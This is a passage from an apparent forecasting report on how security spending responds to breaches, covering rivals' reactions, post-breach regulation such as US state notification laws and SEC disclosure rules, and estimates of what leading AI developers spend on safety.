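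Other studies disagree about whether a breach hurts or helps the target's rivals. Kamiya and colleagues found that successful attacks lowered share prices in the target's industry. But Jeong, Lee and Lim (2019), in *Information security breaches and IT security investments*, examined 118 breaches and found that competitors gained. Wu (2025), in *Essays on Cybersecurity Risks*, also found that rivals often gained after malicious breaches.

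Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose the rivals. A breached shop may lose customers to its closest competitor, but most of the 33 firms in its industry may sell something else or be too small to benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kamiya and colleagues find the opposite of what Wu finds for deliberate attacks. The share price evidence therefore does not show whether a typical rival gains or loses.

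### When a rival has less reason to act

A firm that gains customers from a rival's breach may feel less pressure to improve its own security. Jeong and colleagues report an estimate that Target lost 2% to 10% of its market share after its 2013 breach. Customers who moved to another shop could hardly judge whether its security was better and knew only that it had not been in the news, so that shop benefited without spending anything.

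A firm that could gain customers from a rival's breach can still be alarmed by it. Walmart was well placed to win Target's customers after Target was breached, but its chief information officer responded by stressing the need for continuous testing and stronger network security.

Jeong and colleagues also studied 98 announcements of new security investment and found that competitors' shares rose after these too. They suggest that investors expect one firm's investment to make the whole network safer. If so, a firm can get some of the benefit of a rival's spending for free, which gives it another reason to spend less.

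A field experiment on spam gives more direct evidence that a bad performer can make others complacent. *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison* covered 1,718 networks in eight countries and found that ranking organisations on a public website by how much spam their networks sent cut outgoing spam by about 16%. But the more spam the worst offender sent, the less likely other organisations were to reduce their own. A very bad breach at one firm could similarly make its rivals' security look adequate.

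Worldwide security spending shows no sign of a large reaction to the Target breach. Jeong and colleagues cite Gartner figures showing that it grew 7.9% in 2014 and 8.2% in 2015, both below the 10% projected for 2025. But worldwide totals could easily hide a strong response among American retailers.

### What rivals tell investors

Of the studies here, only Wu's allows a direct comparison between a firm's response to its own breach and to a competitor's. It counts cybersecurity terms in the risk sections of about 70,000 annual reports from American listed firms between 2005 and 2022. The average report had 480 such terms.

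| Extra terms in the next report | After own breach | After a competitor's breach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 24.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| Allowing for the calendar quarter | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30% |
| Allowing for the industry | 25.2 | −0.3 | about zero |
| Allowing for both | 23.0 | −1.5 | about zero |

The estimates that control for industry are more believable. Firms in some industries suffer many breaches and also write more about security every year, so in the basic comparison an industry's general trend can look like a response to competitors' breaches. Once Wu controls for such differences, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 extra terms, or an eighth of the response to a firm's own breach.

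Wu also used several language models and a traditional word list to measure whether the tone of these reports changed after a competitor's breach. Llama 3 and the word list showed a modest change, but GPT-4 and finBERT, a model trained on financial text, did not. This is weak evidence of any change because the result depends so much on the measuring tool.

American companies must file a report to investors within days of an important event. D'Arcy and Basoglu (2022), in *The Influences of Public and Institutional Pressure on Firms' Cybersecurity Disclosures*, found that breaches at other firms in the industry led to fewer mentions of cybersecurity in these reports, unless the firm had also suffered an attack from outside. Firms may prefer not to draw attention to themselves while a rival is in trouble. They could still be spending more on security without mentioning it, so disclosures are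 a poor measure of budgets.

### Learning, regulators and imitation

After a rival is breached, a firm might raise its security spending because it has learned of a weakness they share, because it fears the same regulator, or because it copies other firms. The reason affects how long the spending lasts. Fixing a shared weakness may be a one-off cost, while spending to satisfy a regulator should continue for as long as the regulator seems likely to act.

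Each cause should leave different traces:

| Cause | Which firms respond | What prompts them | What they buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | Firms with the same software, supplier or methods, in any industry | Details of how the attack worked | A fix for that weakness |
| Same regulator | Firms under that regulator, whatever their technology | An investigation or a fine | Audits, record-keeping and legal advice |
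| Imitation | Firms that compare themselves with the one that spent more | A rival's new spending, even without a breach | Whatever the rival bought |

Researchers could separate the causes by studying firms that share only one of these links. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) comes close to this by studying auditors, who can apply lessons from one client to another. Clients were less likely to suffer a breach if their auditors had improved their testing of IT controls, partly through experience with breaches at other clients. That supports learning as a cause, because clients of the same auditor don't necessarily compete with each other or have the same industry regulator.

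A competitor's breach may give a firm little reason to raise its estimate of its own risk. Wu found that a firm's own breach strongly predicted another one, but a competitor's breach did not significantly predict a breach at the firm. Wu suggests another explanation for the second result, that rivals heed the warning and so avoid the next attack. The estimate for competitors' breaches is also too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 40% in the firm's odds of a breach.

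Some evidence for imitation comes from Finland, where Shao, Siponen and Liu (2020) surveyed security managers at 106 organisations for *Shall We Follow?*. They concluded that following others is an important alternative to weighing costs and benefits. In their theory, a manager with a good reputation has a lot to lose if an unusual decision goes wrong, but can share the blame if everyone else made the same decision.

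The survey questions hardly test whether firms copy each other's security spending. *To Calculate or To Follow Others*, an earlier version of the study by Shao, Siponen and Pahnila, shows that "investment" meant how fully an organisation applied a security standard, not how much money it spent. The researchers measured following by asking whether managers had chosen the standard purely by their own preferences, but a manager whose regulator requires the standard would also answer no. Managers who followed others in this sense did apply standards more fully, and following was more strongly linked to fuller application than mandatory rules were. But the best predictor was how well managers thought they could foresee the benefits, which looks more like weighing costs and benefits than copying.

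Better evidence comes from a study of American hospitals by Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2019), *The Changing Tides of Investments and Strategies*, which found that hospitals' security investments moved towards the industry norm over time. This could be imitation, but a hospital that makes one unusually large purchase will also look closer to the norm the next year without imitating anyone.

Total spending does not rise just because firms move their budgets towards the average. Suppose five developers have equal budgets and one spends 25% more after an incident, which raises the average by 5%. If all five then move to the new average, the other four spend 5% more, but the first cuts its increase from 25% to 5%, so the industry total is unchanged.

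Imitation raises total security spending only if firms copy increases more readily than cuts, and one experiment suggests that they do. In *The Influence of Ethical Beliefs and Attitudes, Norms, and Prior Outcomes*, managers read about a finance chief who either invested in security or did not. Managers' stated plans mainly followed the example when the finance chief invested, but they made up their own minds when the chief did not. Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, the difference is good evidence that the example influenced the managers' answers, but the managers were not spending real money.

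No study here isolates the effect of fear of a regulator. A useful test would compare firms that use the same technology in different jurisdictions. The three causes would be especially hard to separate among leading AI developers, because these firms use similar methods, answer to many of the same regulators and watch each other closely.

### The ratio for the forecast

Wu's ratios range from about zero to a third, and the lower figures are more reliable. Gallagher found a ratio of about a third for communities that only saw a flood on television. That figure is based on actual purchases, but the buyers were households that were not competing with each other.

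If rivals respond, the estimates for breached firms are slightly too low, because Mutallimov et al. and Hajizada et al. both took their comparison firms from the same industry. If those firms responded 15% as strongly as the breached ones, a measured rise of 15% would mean a true rise of almost 18%. That is well within the assumed range of 5% to 25%, so the forecast includes no adjustment for it.

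The forecast assumes that each rival's percentage increase in security spending is 15% of the increase at the firm that had the incident (range zero to one third). The 15% figure is a judgement, because no study measures rivals' security budgets, and it excludes spending that new laws require. After an ordinary publicised breach, a rival would spend about 2% more than its baseline (range zero to 5%). If a salient incident led the affected firm to raise its own spending by 25%, each rival would spend about 4% more (range zero to 8%). With five developers that have equal baseline spending, the industry's total would rise by about 8%, compared with 5% if the rivals' spending didn't change.

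## Which rules follow breaches, and what they do to spending

A law passed after a breach can raise security spending for longer than the breach does. But many large breaches lead to no law, some laws take years to pass, and laws that only require disclosure seem to change security budgets very little.

A rule counts as binding here if a regulator or court can enforce it against firms other than the one that suffered the breach.

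### Four cases

ChoicePoint, an American data broker, disclosed in February 2005 that criminals posing as customers had obtained records on about 145,000 people. Only California then had a general law requiring firms to tell people about such a breach. Its governor had signed the law in September 2002 and it took effect in July 2003, according to Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*. A table in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, by Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), shows ten more states with laws in 2005 and another 14 in 2006. Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018. A few of the table's dates are probably late, since it has 42 states with laws by the end of 2009 and Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, count 45. Congress held at least four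 hearings on the subject in 2005 but passed no general law.

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the American east coast for several days. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, ordered operators to report incidents and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. The directives expire after a year unless TSA renews them. It has done so repeatedly, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

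Congress passed a broader law in March 2022, ten months after the pipeline attack. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will make firms in essential industries report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but none has to yet. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a draft of the rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The review was still going on five and a half years after the attack, when Mascellino (2026) reported on it in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* on 10 November.

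The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, took longer to make them report breaches to investors. It issued guidance in 2011 and 2018, according to the legal news site JD Supra. It proposed a binding rule in March 2022 and adopted it on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, as Mintz's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Rules for Public Companies* (2023) describes. Under Item 1.05 of the SEC's form for urgent news, a company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC (2023) also requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees it.

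No single breach clearly prompted the SEC's rule. A plausible starting point is December 2020, when the public learned that hackers had used software from SolarWinds to get into government agencies and large firms. The SEC voted on the rule 31 months later, and most companies had to comply 36 months after the hack became public.

Equifax, the credit bureau, announced in September 2017 that a breach had exposed the financial information of 147 million people. Congressional committees questioned its former chief executive the next month. In May 2018 Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files, and in June New York's financial regulator extended its security rules to credit bureaus. Congress did not pass a general law on data security or breach notification. Vaaler and Greenwood were still arguing for one in late 2023.

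| Breach | Rule | Months from breach to rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChoicePoint, February 2005 | State notification laws | Up to 10 for the first ten states, up to 22 for the next 14 | In force in every state |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Pipeline directives | Less than 1 | Temporary but renewed; permanent rule proposed in 2024 |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Incident-reporting law | 10 to the law, at least 66 to the duty to report | Detailed rule under White House review in November 2026 |
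| SolarWinds, December 2020 | SEC's Item 1.05 | 31 to the vote, 36 to the duty to report | In force, but banks want it repealed |
| Equifax, September 2017 | General federal law | None after 74 | Not passed by late 2023 |

### Whether the breach caused the rule

California's law came 29 months before the ChoicePoint breach, so the breach cannot have caused it. The law may have caused the scandal. ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians, because only they had a legal right to be told, and notified people elsewhere after an outcry. Every later state law used California's as its basic template, according to research that Murciano-Goroff cites.

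The breach does seem to have affected when the other states acted. None of them passed a law in 2003 or 2004, although they could have copied California's, and 24 passed one in the two years after ChoicePoint. Some would probably have followed California anyway once its law had been in force for a while, but such a sudden jump is hard to explain without the publicity of 2005.

The Colonial Pipeline attack is much more clearly linked to the pipeline directives than to the 2022 law. TSA issued the directives within weeks, in response to the attack and for the same industry. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns after both SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, and adds that fears of cyberattacks connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. The invasion began less than three weeks before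 the president signed the law.

Regulators also propose rules without a particular breach prompting them, as the European Commission did in January 2012 with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR introduced very large fines for mishandling personal data, and the British version had the largest effect on security hiring of any rule discussed below.

A breach therefore often brings forward a rule that somebody had already drafted, and only the spending in the years gained is an effect of the breach. Suppose a law costs an industry $50 million a year in extra security and would have passed six years from now. If a breach leads legislators to pass it in two years, the breach adds four years of spending, or $200 million. A forecaster who treated the $50 million a year as a permanent effect of the breach would double-count it from the sixth year on, when the baseline already includes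 it.

Whether regulators already had a draft to copy or a power to use also explains most of the difference in speed. TSA already had the authority to issue emergency orders and took three weeks. States that could copy California took between a few months and two years. CISA had to write a new rule for thousands of firms in very different industries and has not finished.

### What notification laws did to firms

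A notification law makes a breach more expensive for a firm, mainly by letting customers know about it. The law doesn't require any security spending, so the firm decides how much to pay to avoid that expense. In the Gordon–Loeb model, the law raises the firm's loss L without changing the probability v.

Breach notification laws affect security spending only if customers punish firms for breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says the laws are supposed to work mainly by threatening a firm's reputation and sales, and considers their effectiveness unsettled. Bana and colleagues cite evidence that people who receive a notice tend to do nothing. State penalties add little pressure, since a large firm would hardly change its security budget to avoid a fine of $10,000. Romanosky and colleagues report that this was the maximum in Arizona and Arkansas, and that the maximum was $25,000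 in Connecticut and Idaho and $500,000 in Florida, though many states set no maximum.

The most direct evidence on what firms did comes from their web servers. A server usually reports its software version when a computer requests a web page, and the Internet Archive has been saving these replies for decades. Murciano-Goroff used them to track the server software of 213,810 American companies from 2000 to 2018. Companies with older server software were more likely to suffer a breach, so prompt updating is a reasonable sign of how seriously a firm takes security.

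After California passed its law, firms headquartered there ran server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. In another version of the estimate, the difference was 0.33 months, or about ten days. For companies with the most popular websites, it was about a month. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest.

The true effect may be somewhat larger. The law protected Californian customers wherever the firm was based, so a national retailer in Ohio had to obey it, but the study counts that retailer in the comparison group. Server updates take staff time but are often free to download, so a 2% change in the age of server software does not mean a 2% change in spending. Still, if the law had led firms to overhaul their security, their server software should have become more than ten days newer.

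*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms were also more likely to increase cybersecurity investment after their state passed a disclosure law. The return that shareholders demanded fell, which suggests that they considered the firms less risky. It fell less at firms that had already acted to reduce cyber risk. Murciano-Goroff also cites research by Miller and Tucker, who found more encryption where the law excused firms from reporting the loss of encrypted data. This is a warning that firms buy the protection the law rewards, which in this case makes stolen data useless but does not keep intruders out.

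### Identity theft and breach counts

If notification laws made firms much safer, identity theft should have fallen. Romanosky and colleagues used consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from every state between 2002 and 2009. They compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet. In the published version, they found that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%, compared with 5.7% in an earlier draft.

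All of this could come from consumers protecting themselves rather than from better security. A person who hears about a breach can cancel a card or freeze a credit file, which prevents theft even if the firm has changed nothing. The researchers expected both effects but could not separate them. The complaints also come from victims, so a law that raises awareness of identity theft could lead more of them to complain, which would hide part of the law's benefit.

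Vaaler and Greenwood studied a longer period, from 2005 to 2019, and found no fall in the number of breaches or of records lost. They also found no difference for particular kinds of law, such as those that let customers sue. Identity theft fell up to 2010, which agrees with Romanosky and colleagues, but did not change significantly over the whole period.

This result is weaker evidence against the laws than it looks, because notification laws make firms report breaches they could previously keep quiet. The recorded number should therefore rise even if the true number stays the same. If a law cut real breaches by 20% and raised the share that became public from 60% to 75%, the recorded number would not change. Romanosky and colleagues decided that counting breaches was unlikely to be useful because of this reporting effect.

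The comparison also gets harder with time, because by 2018 every state had a law, and national firms had been subject to California's since 2003. Vaaler and Greenwood used a common regression that can partly compare new adopters with earlier ones, a problem Roth and colleagues warn about. At least one study that compared individual firms instead of states found that breaches fell after the laws. The laws may have prevented some breaches, but the evidence doesn't support a large effect. Vaaler and Greenwood blame inconsistent standards between states and poor information for the public. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research that also stresses how much the laws differ, for instance in whether firms must tell a regulator and who can sue them.

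### What larger and more frequent fines did

Britain raised its maximum data protection fine to a level that a large firm would notice. Until 2018, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could impose at most £500,000. The Data Protection Act 2018, which put the GDPR into British law, raised the maximum to £17.5 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. In 2015, Britain had already made some fines easier to impose by removing the need to prove substantial damage or distress.

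In *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum ranked industries by how many of their firms the ICO had taken action against, then compared job advertisements in the most exposed quarter with those in the rest within the same local labour markets. Demand for security skills grew at the same pace in both groups until 2015. Relative to the other industries, the share of advertisements asking for these skills in the exposed industries was up 26% in 2016 to 2018 and 52% in 2019 and 2020. Only about 1% of advertisements asked for these skills in 2015, so the 52% rise brought the share to roughly 1.5%.

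The 26% more likely reflects firms preparing for the GDPR than an effect of easier fines. The 2015 change applied to the law on marketing calls, emails and cookies, which gives a firm little reason to hire someone who can stop hackers. The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016, two years before it took effect, and the difference in hiring became clear only in 2017. The estimate for 2016 to 2018 became less reliable when Koutroumpis and colleagues left out manufacturing, while the later rise shrank only from 52% to 42%.

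The 52% also can't be attributed to the higher maximum fine alone, because the new law also made firms report breaches to the ICO within 72 hours and gave people new rights over their data. The expected fine was tiny for most firms. For example, a firm with a 10% chance of a breach each year, and a 1% chance that a breach leads to the maximum fine of £17.5 million, would have an expected fine of £17,500 a year, far less than one engineer's salary. Either managers greatly overestimated the risk of a fine, or they hired people to carry out the law's other requirements.

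A rise in job advertisements also doesn't mean an equal rise in staff. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 security workers, of whom a fifth leave each year, a 52% rise in hiring would make the team 19% larger after two years. If half the security budget goes on staff, as in the estimate for breached firms, the budget would rise by about 9%. Purchases of security products might have risen too, but the study did not measure them.

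The response came from firms that collected and analysed a lot of data, while firms with less data showed no significant change. Firms with plenty of cash also responded more. That may help explain the finding in *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* that American firms held more cash after their states passed notification laws. A firm that expects to need security staff or lawyers may save for them in advance.

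The new law also had a downside. In the exposed industries, the entry rate of new firms fell by up to 1.4 percentage points from an average of 12%, and the closure rate rose by up to 0.9 points from 7%. Some of the money spent on security might therefore otherwise have gone into starting new businesses. But Brexit and the pandemic happened in the same years, and they may have hurt the exposed industries more than others.

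### Why rules last and how they weaken

ChoicePoint settled with the FTC in January 2006 and agreed to outside security audits every two years for 20 years. Regular audits make managers review security even when nothing has gone wrong, so they work against the fading attention that seems to reduce spending as time passes after a breach.

Rules also create jobs, because a firm that must report breaches within 72 hours needs someone who can recognise one and someone who knows the law. Those employees have a professional interest in keeping the budget, and a finance director who wants to cut it has to accept a legal risk. In Britain the number of fines fell after 2018, but exposed industries advertised even more security jobs. The threat of enforcement and the duties themselves apparently kept hiring up for at least two years.

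Much of this work may do little for security. Paying a lawyer to draft notices to customers is symbolic spending as defined earlier, even if the notices are necessary. Bana and colleagues cite a study which found that firms commonly treat breaches "merely as public relations problems" while their security stays lax. The SEC's rule requires a company to describe its security but does not require the security to be good. Companies also decide for themselves whether an incident is material. Block studied every report that companies had filed under Item 1.05 in almost two years, and there were only 54. Few incidents may have been material, or companies may have interpreted "material" narrowly.

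Enforcement is often mild. Koutroumpis and colleagues report that in an average year between 2012 and mid-2018, the ICO's actions against businesses were 478 requests for one-off changes, 329 pieces of advice, 11 improvement plans, 3 enforcement notices and 5 fines. Fewer than one case in a hundred ended in a fine. In the United States, the SEC sued SolarWinds over its statements about security but dropped the case in November 2025, according to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*.

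Regulators can also weaken or withdraw a rule before it takes effect. The SEC's final cybersecurity disclosure rule left out proposed requirements to disclose how companies prevent and detect attacks, how they plan to recover, and which directors understand cybersecurity, according to Chertoff Group's *SEC Publishes Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosure Final Rule*. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, reports that in June 2025 the SEC withdrew a related proposal, which would have made brokers and similar firms notify it of serious incidents immediately.

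Opponents can keep seeking a rule's repeal for years after it takes effect. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. In April 2026 they repeated the request and also asked the SEC to repeal the requirement for a yearly description of cyber risk management, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (2026). ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, argues that detailed disclosures burden small banks and help attackers plan.

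They had reason to expect the SEC to be sympathetic, because in January 2026 its chairman had asked for ideas on cutting back company disclosures that investors do not need (Atkins (2026), *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). One idea, according to Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*, is to simplify the yearly cybersecurity description to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". If disclosure does change practices, this simplification would remove the main security benefit of disclosure. The SEC's 2026 proposals have so far mostly covered other subjects. WilmerHale's *SEC rulemaking updates capital markets edition* (2026) lists one to rescind the SEC's climate disclosure rules, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) deals with executives' pay.

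Some laws expire. American Banker reports that a law on sharing information about cyberattacks reached the end of its ten-year term in September 2025. Congress passed short extensions and then renewed it only until September 2026. The banks that want to abolish the SEC's rule wanted to keep this one, so business does not oppose every security law. Firms seem to object most to rules that expose their failures.

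### The rate and the lag for the forecast

Nobody has counted how many salient breaches led to binding rules. We can't estimate the rate from the cases above, because people remember ChoicePoint and Colonial Pipeline partly for the rules that followed. A breach that alarmed the public but changed no law is much less likely to appear in a history of regulation.

A fairer sample would include breaches chosen for reasons other than the rules that followed them. Vaaler and Greenwood open their study with four, chosen to show how many people breaches affect: Adobe in 2013, Adult Friend Finder in 2016, Equifax in 2017 and Facebook in 2021. Only one of the four, Equifax, has a clear link to new binding rules for other firms, and those rules covered only credit bureaus. None has a clear link to a general federal law.

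Adding Target, ChoicePoint, SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline makes eight breaches, of which three or four led to a binding rule, depending on whether the SEC's rule is counted as a result of SolarWinds. This higher rate, 38% to 50%, suffers from the selection problem. The lower rate may be biased the other way, because a breach can expose hundreds of millions of accounts without interesting legislators much. It is also weak evidence because it comes from only four breaches. If the true rate were 60%, there would still be about an 18% chance that at most one of the four led to a rule.

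The lag between a breach and the rule that follows depends on which step a forecaster counts. The quickest directive took three weeks, the first wave of state laws took up to 22 months, and the SEC's rule took three years to bind companies. The reporting duty in the 2022 law has still not begun after five and a half years. Spending can start before the legal deadline, as British hiring did, so the date a rule becomes certain matters as well as the date it takes effect.

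The forecast assumes a 25% chance that a salient incident leads to a binding rule for other firms within three years (range 5% to 50%). The rule takes effect about two years after the incident (range one month to more than five and a half years). A rule that only requires disclosure raises security spending at the firms it covers by about 2% of baseline (range zero to 5%), and one with large fines raises it by about 10% (range zero to 20%). These spending figures are judgements based on data about server software and job advertisements. Multiplying them by the 25% chance of a rule gives an expected increase of 0.5% to 2.5%. Unlike a firm's own response to a breach, this spending does not fade while authorities enforce the rule, but the forecast should stop attributing it to the incident once the same rule would have been introduced anyway.

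## What AI developers spend on safety now

The leading AI developers together probably spend about $2 billion a year on safety. The true figure could be as low as $400 million or as high as $8 billion, because the only evidence is a few partial disclosures and outsiders' rough estimates. The estimate is for mid-2026, before that summer's AI incidents could have changed budgets.

### What the companies disclose

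Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) present its unusual ownership structure as part of a commitment to AI safety. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of advanced AI. The cover pages give no dollar amount for that commitment, and American accounting rules don't require companies to report safety spending separately from other research and development.

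In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main points from the filing. They include $131 billion of cash on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, but no safety budget. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. That would make sense in a document for investors, who may see a costly principle as a risk. With so much cash, Anthropic could spend far more on safety if its managers wanted to.

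Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win large business customers, so some of its safety spending would make commercial sense even if no incident ever happened. When Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion, it listed safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) first among the uses of the money. It gave no amount, and the order of a list in a press release is weak evidence of how the company will divide the money.

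Other developers' accounts are no more useful. Google's parent company and Meta report total research and development spending, but the totals include much besides AI. Developers have also become more secretive in general. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, with large gaps in what they disclose about computing power.

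### What counts as safety work

A wider definition can make the same company's safety spending look several times larger. Take an invented developer that spends $10 billion on research and development in half a year:

| Work counted | Added | Running total | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on models that deceive or disobey | $150m | $150m | 1.5% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $50m | $200m | 2% |
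| Safeguards against misuse by customers | $200m | $400m | 4% |
| Monitoring of the company's own AI agents | $100m | $500m | 5% |
| Security against theft of the models | $300m | $800m | 8% |

The forecast counts the first four rows because they are meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. It leaves out security against theft because a company would protect its most valuable property even if its models were harmless.

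Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, and it counts any work that improves a model's abilities as capabilities work, even if that work also improves safety. If the invented developer spends another $1 billion on such work, its safety share is 5% under this rule and 15% if all of that work counts as safety.

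Spending on safeguards is also hard to measure. Developers run classifiers, programs that check customers' requests for misuse, every time somebody uses the product. The cost probably appears in the accounts under serving customers, so measuring safety spending as a share of research and development would leave it out. In a hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen, classifiers use 4% of a company's computing power and research without capability benefits uses another 4%, so including the classifiers doubles the total.

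Stanford HAI uses a much wider category, "responsible AI", which also covers privacy, fairness and environmental sustainability. Under that definition, a developer could count money spent on reducing its data centres' water use, even though that work doesn't prevent the kind of harm the forecast is about.

### Anthropic's research budget

Anthropic probably spent about $10 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, an estimate based on its computing bill, revenue and profit. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. At fourfold growth a year, it would have spent about $7 billion in the second quarter and $5 billion in the first, or $12 billion for the half-year. That total covers both research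 and serving customers.

According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of about $559 million. Its costs would then be about $10.3 billion, which leaves roughly $3 billion after computing. Over the half-year, staff and other costs might come to $5 billion. If research took $7 billion of the computing and $3 billion of the rest, the total is $10 billion. Multiplying this by possible safety shares gives a wide range:

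| Safety share | First half of 2026 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100m | $200m |
| 5% | $500m | $1,000m |
| 10% | $1,000m | $2,000m |

The split between research and customers is a guess, so the $10 billion estimate could be off by several billion. The true figure can't be much more than $17 billion, which is roughly the company's total spending.

Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee above $1.2 million a year. At that rate, $3 billion would pay for 5,000 people for six months.

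### Computing power

The best evidence on the share that goes to safety comes from Anthropic, which disclosed how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic said it published the figure because computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

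The 6% probably understates Anthropic's total safety effort. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the figure excludes classifiers and any work that improves both safety and capabilities. Safety research also usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so safety's share of staff time could be higher than 6%. However, the figure covers a single week, and a large training run in another week could push the share down sharply even with no cut to the safety budget. The figure also comes from a company that benefits from a reputation for safety.

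News outlets covering the same disclosure also report a 12% figure, but they define it differently. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing power used in AI-driven research, while EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. The forecast does not use this figure.

A pledge of computing power can be worth much less than it sounds. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged amount would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's computing power, because it was based on what the company had in 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples every year. If its capacity had grown equally fast,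 20% of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total three years later.

### Safety staff

The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested in March that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She says investment in these roles looks negligible next to spending on making AI more powerful.

If the plane holds 300 people and each costs as much as an average Anthropic employee, the total is $360 million a year. That is almost certainly too low as an estimate of safety spending, because it leaves out computing power and engineers who spend part of their time on safety. It also leaves out automated work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week for further checks, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer, so software does nearly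 all of the routine checking.

Headcount is still a reason not to assume that safety's share of spending is very high. If 6% of the $3 billion assumed for Anthropic's research staff and related costs went on safety employees, it would pay for 300 people, enough to fill Olson's plane from one company. A 10% share would make the mismatch with Olson's count larger. Either safety has a smaller share of staff than of computing power, or Olson counted only the most specialised roles.

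Developers have said little about how many staff work on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, surveyed companies for its regular assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), and asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and its team works on immediate problems such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic and Meta named some of their teams. A list of teams is a poor substitute for a headcount because it can grow when a company splits a department in two.

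### Published research and safety grades

AI developers' own publications give some evidence on whether safety's share is rising or falling. Lennart Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used an AI model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. By the end of 2025, safety's share of these publications had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

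These shares probably overstate how much of the companies' research is about safety. One commenter on a repost of Finke's study pointed out that developers rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, but have less reason to hide safety research. However, another commenter noted that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate blog on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), which makes Anthropic's share look too low. Google DeepMind's many scientific papers unrelated to its main AI models also lower its share.

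The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that took twenty people a year. Finke suggests that the fall at Anthropic may have happened only because its product teams began to publish more. The trend is therefore weak evidence that safety's share of the budget fell, and no evidence that the company spent fewer dollars on safety.

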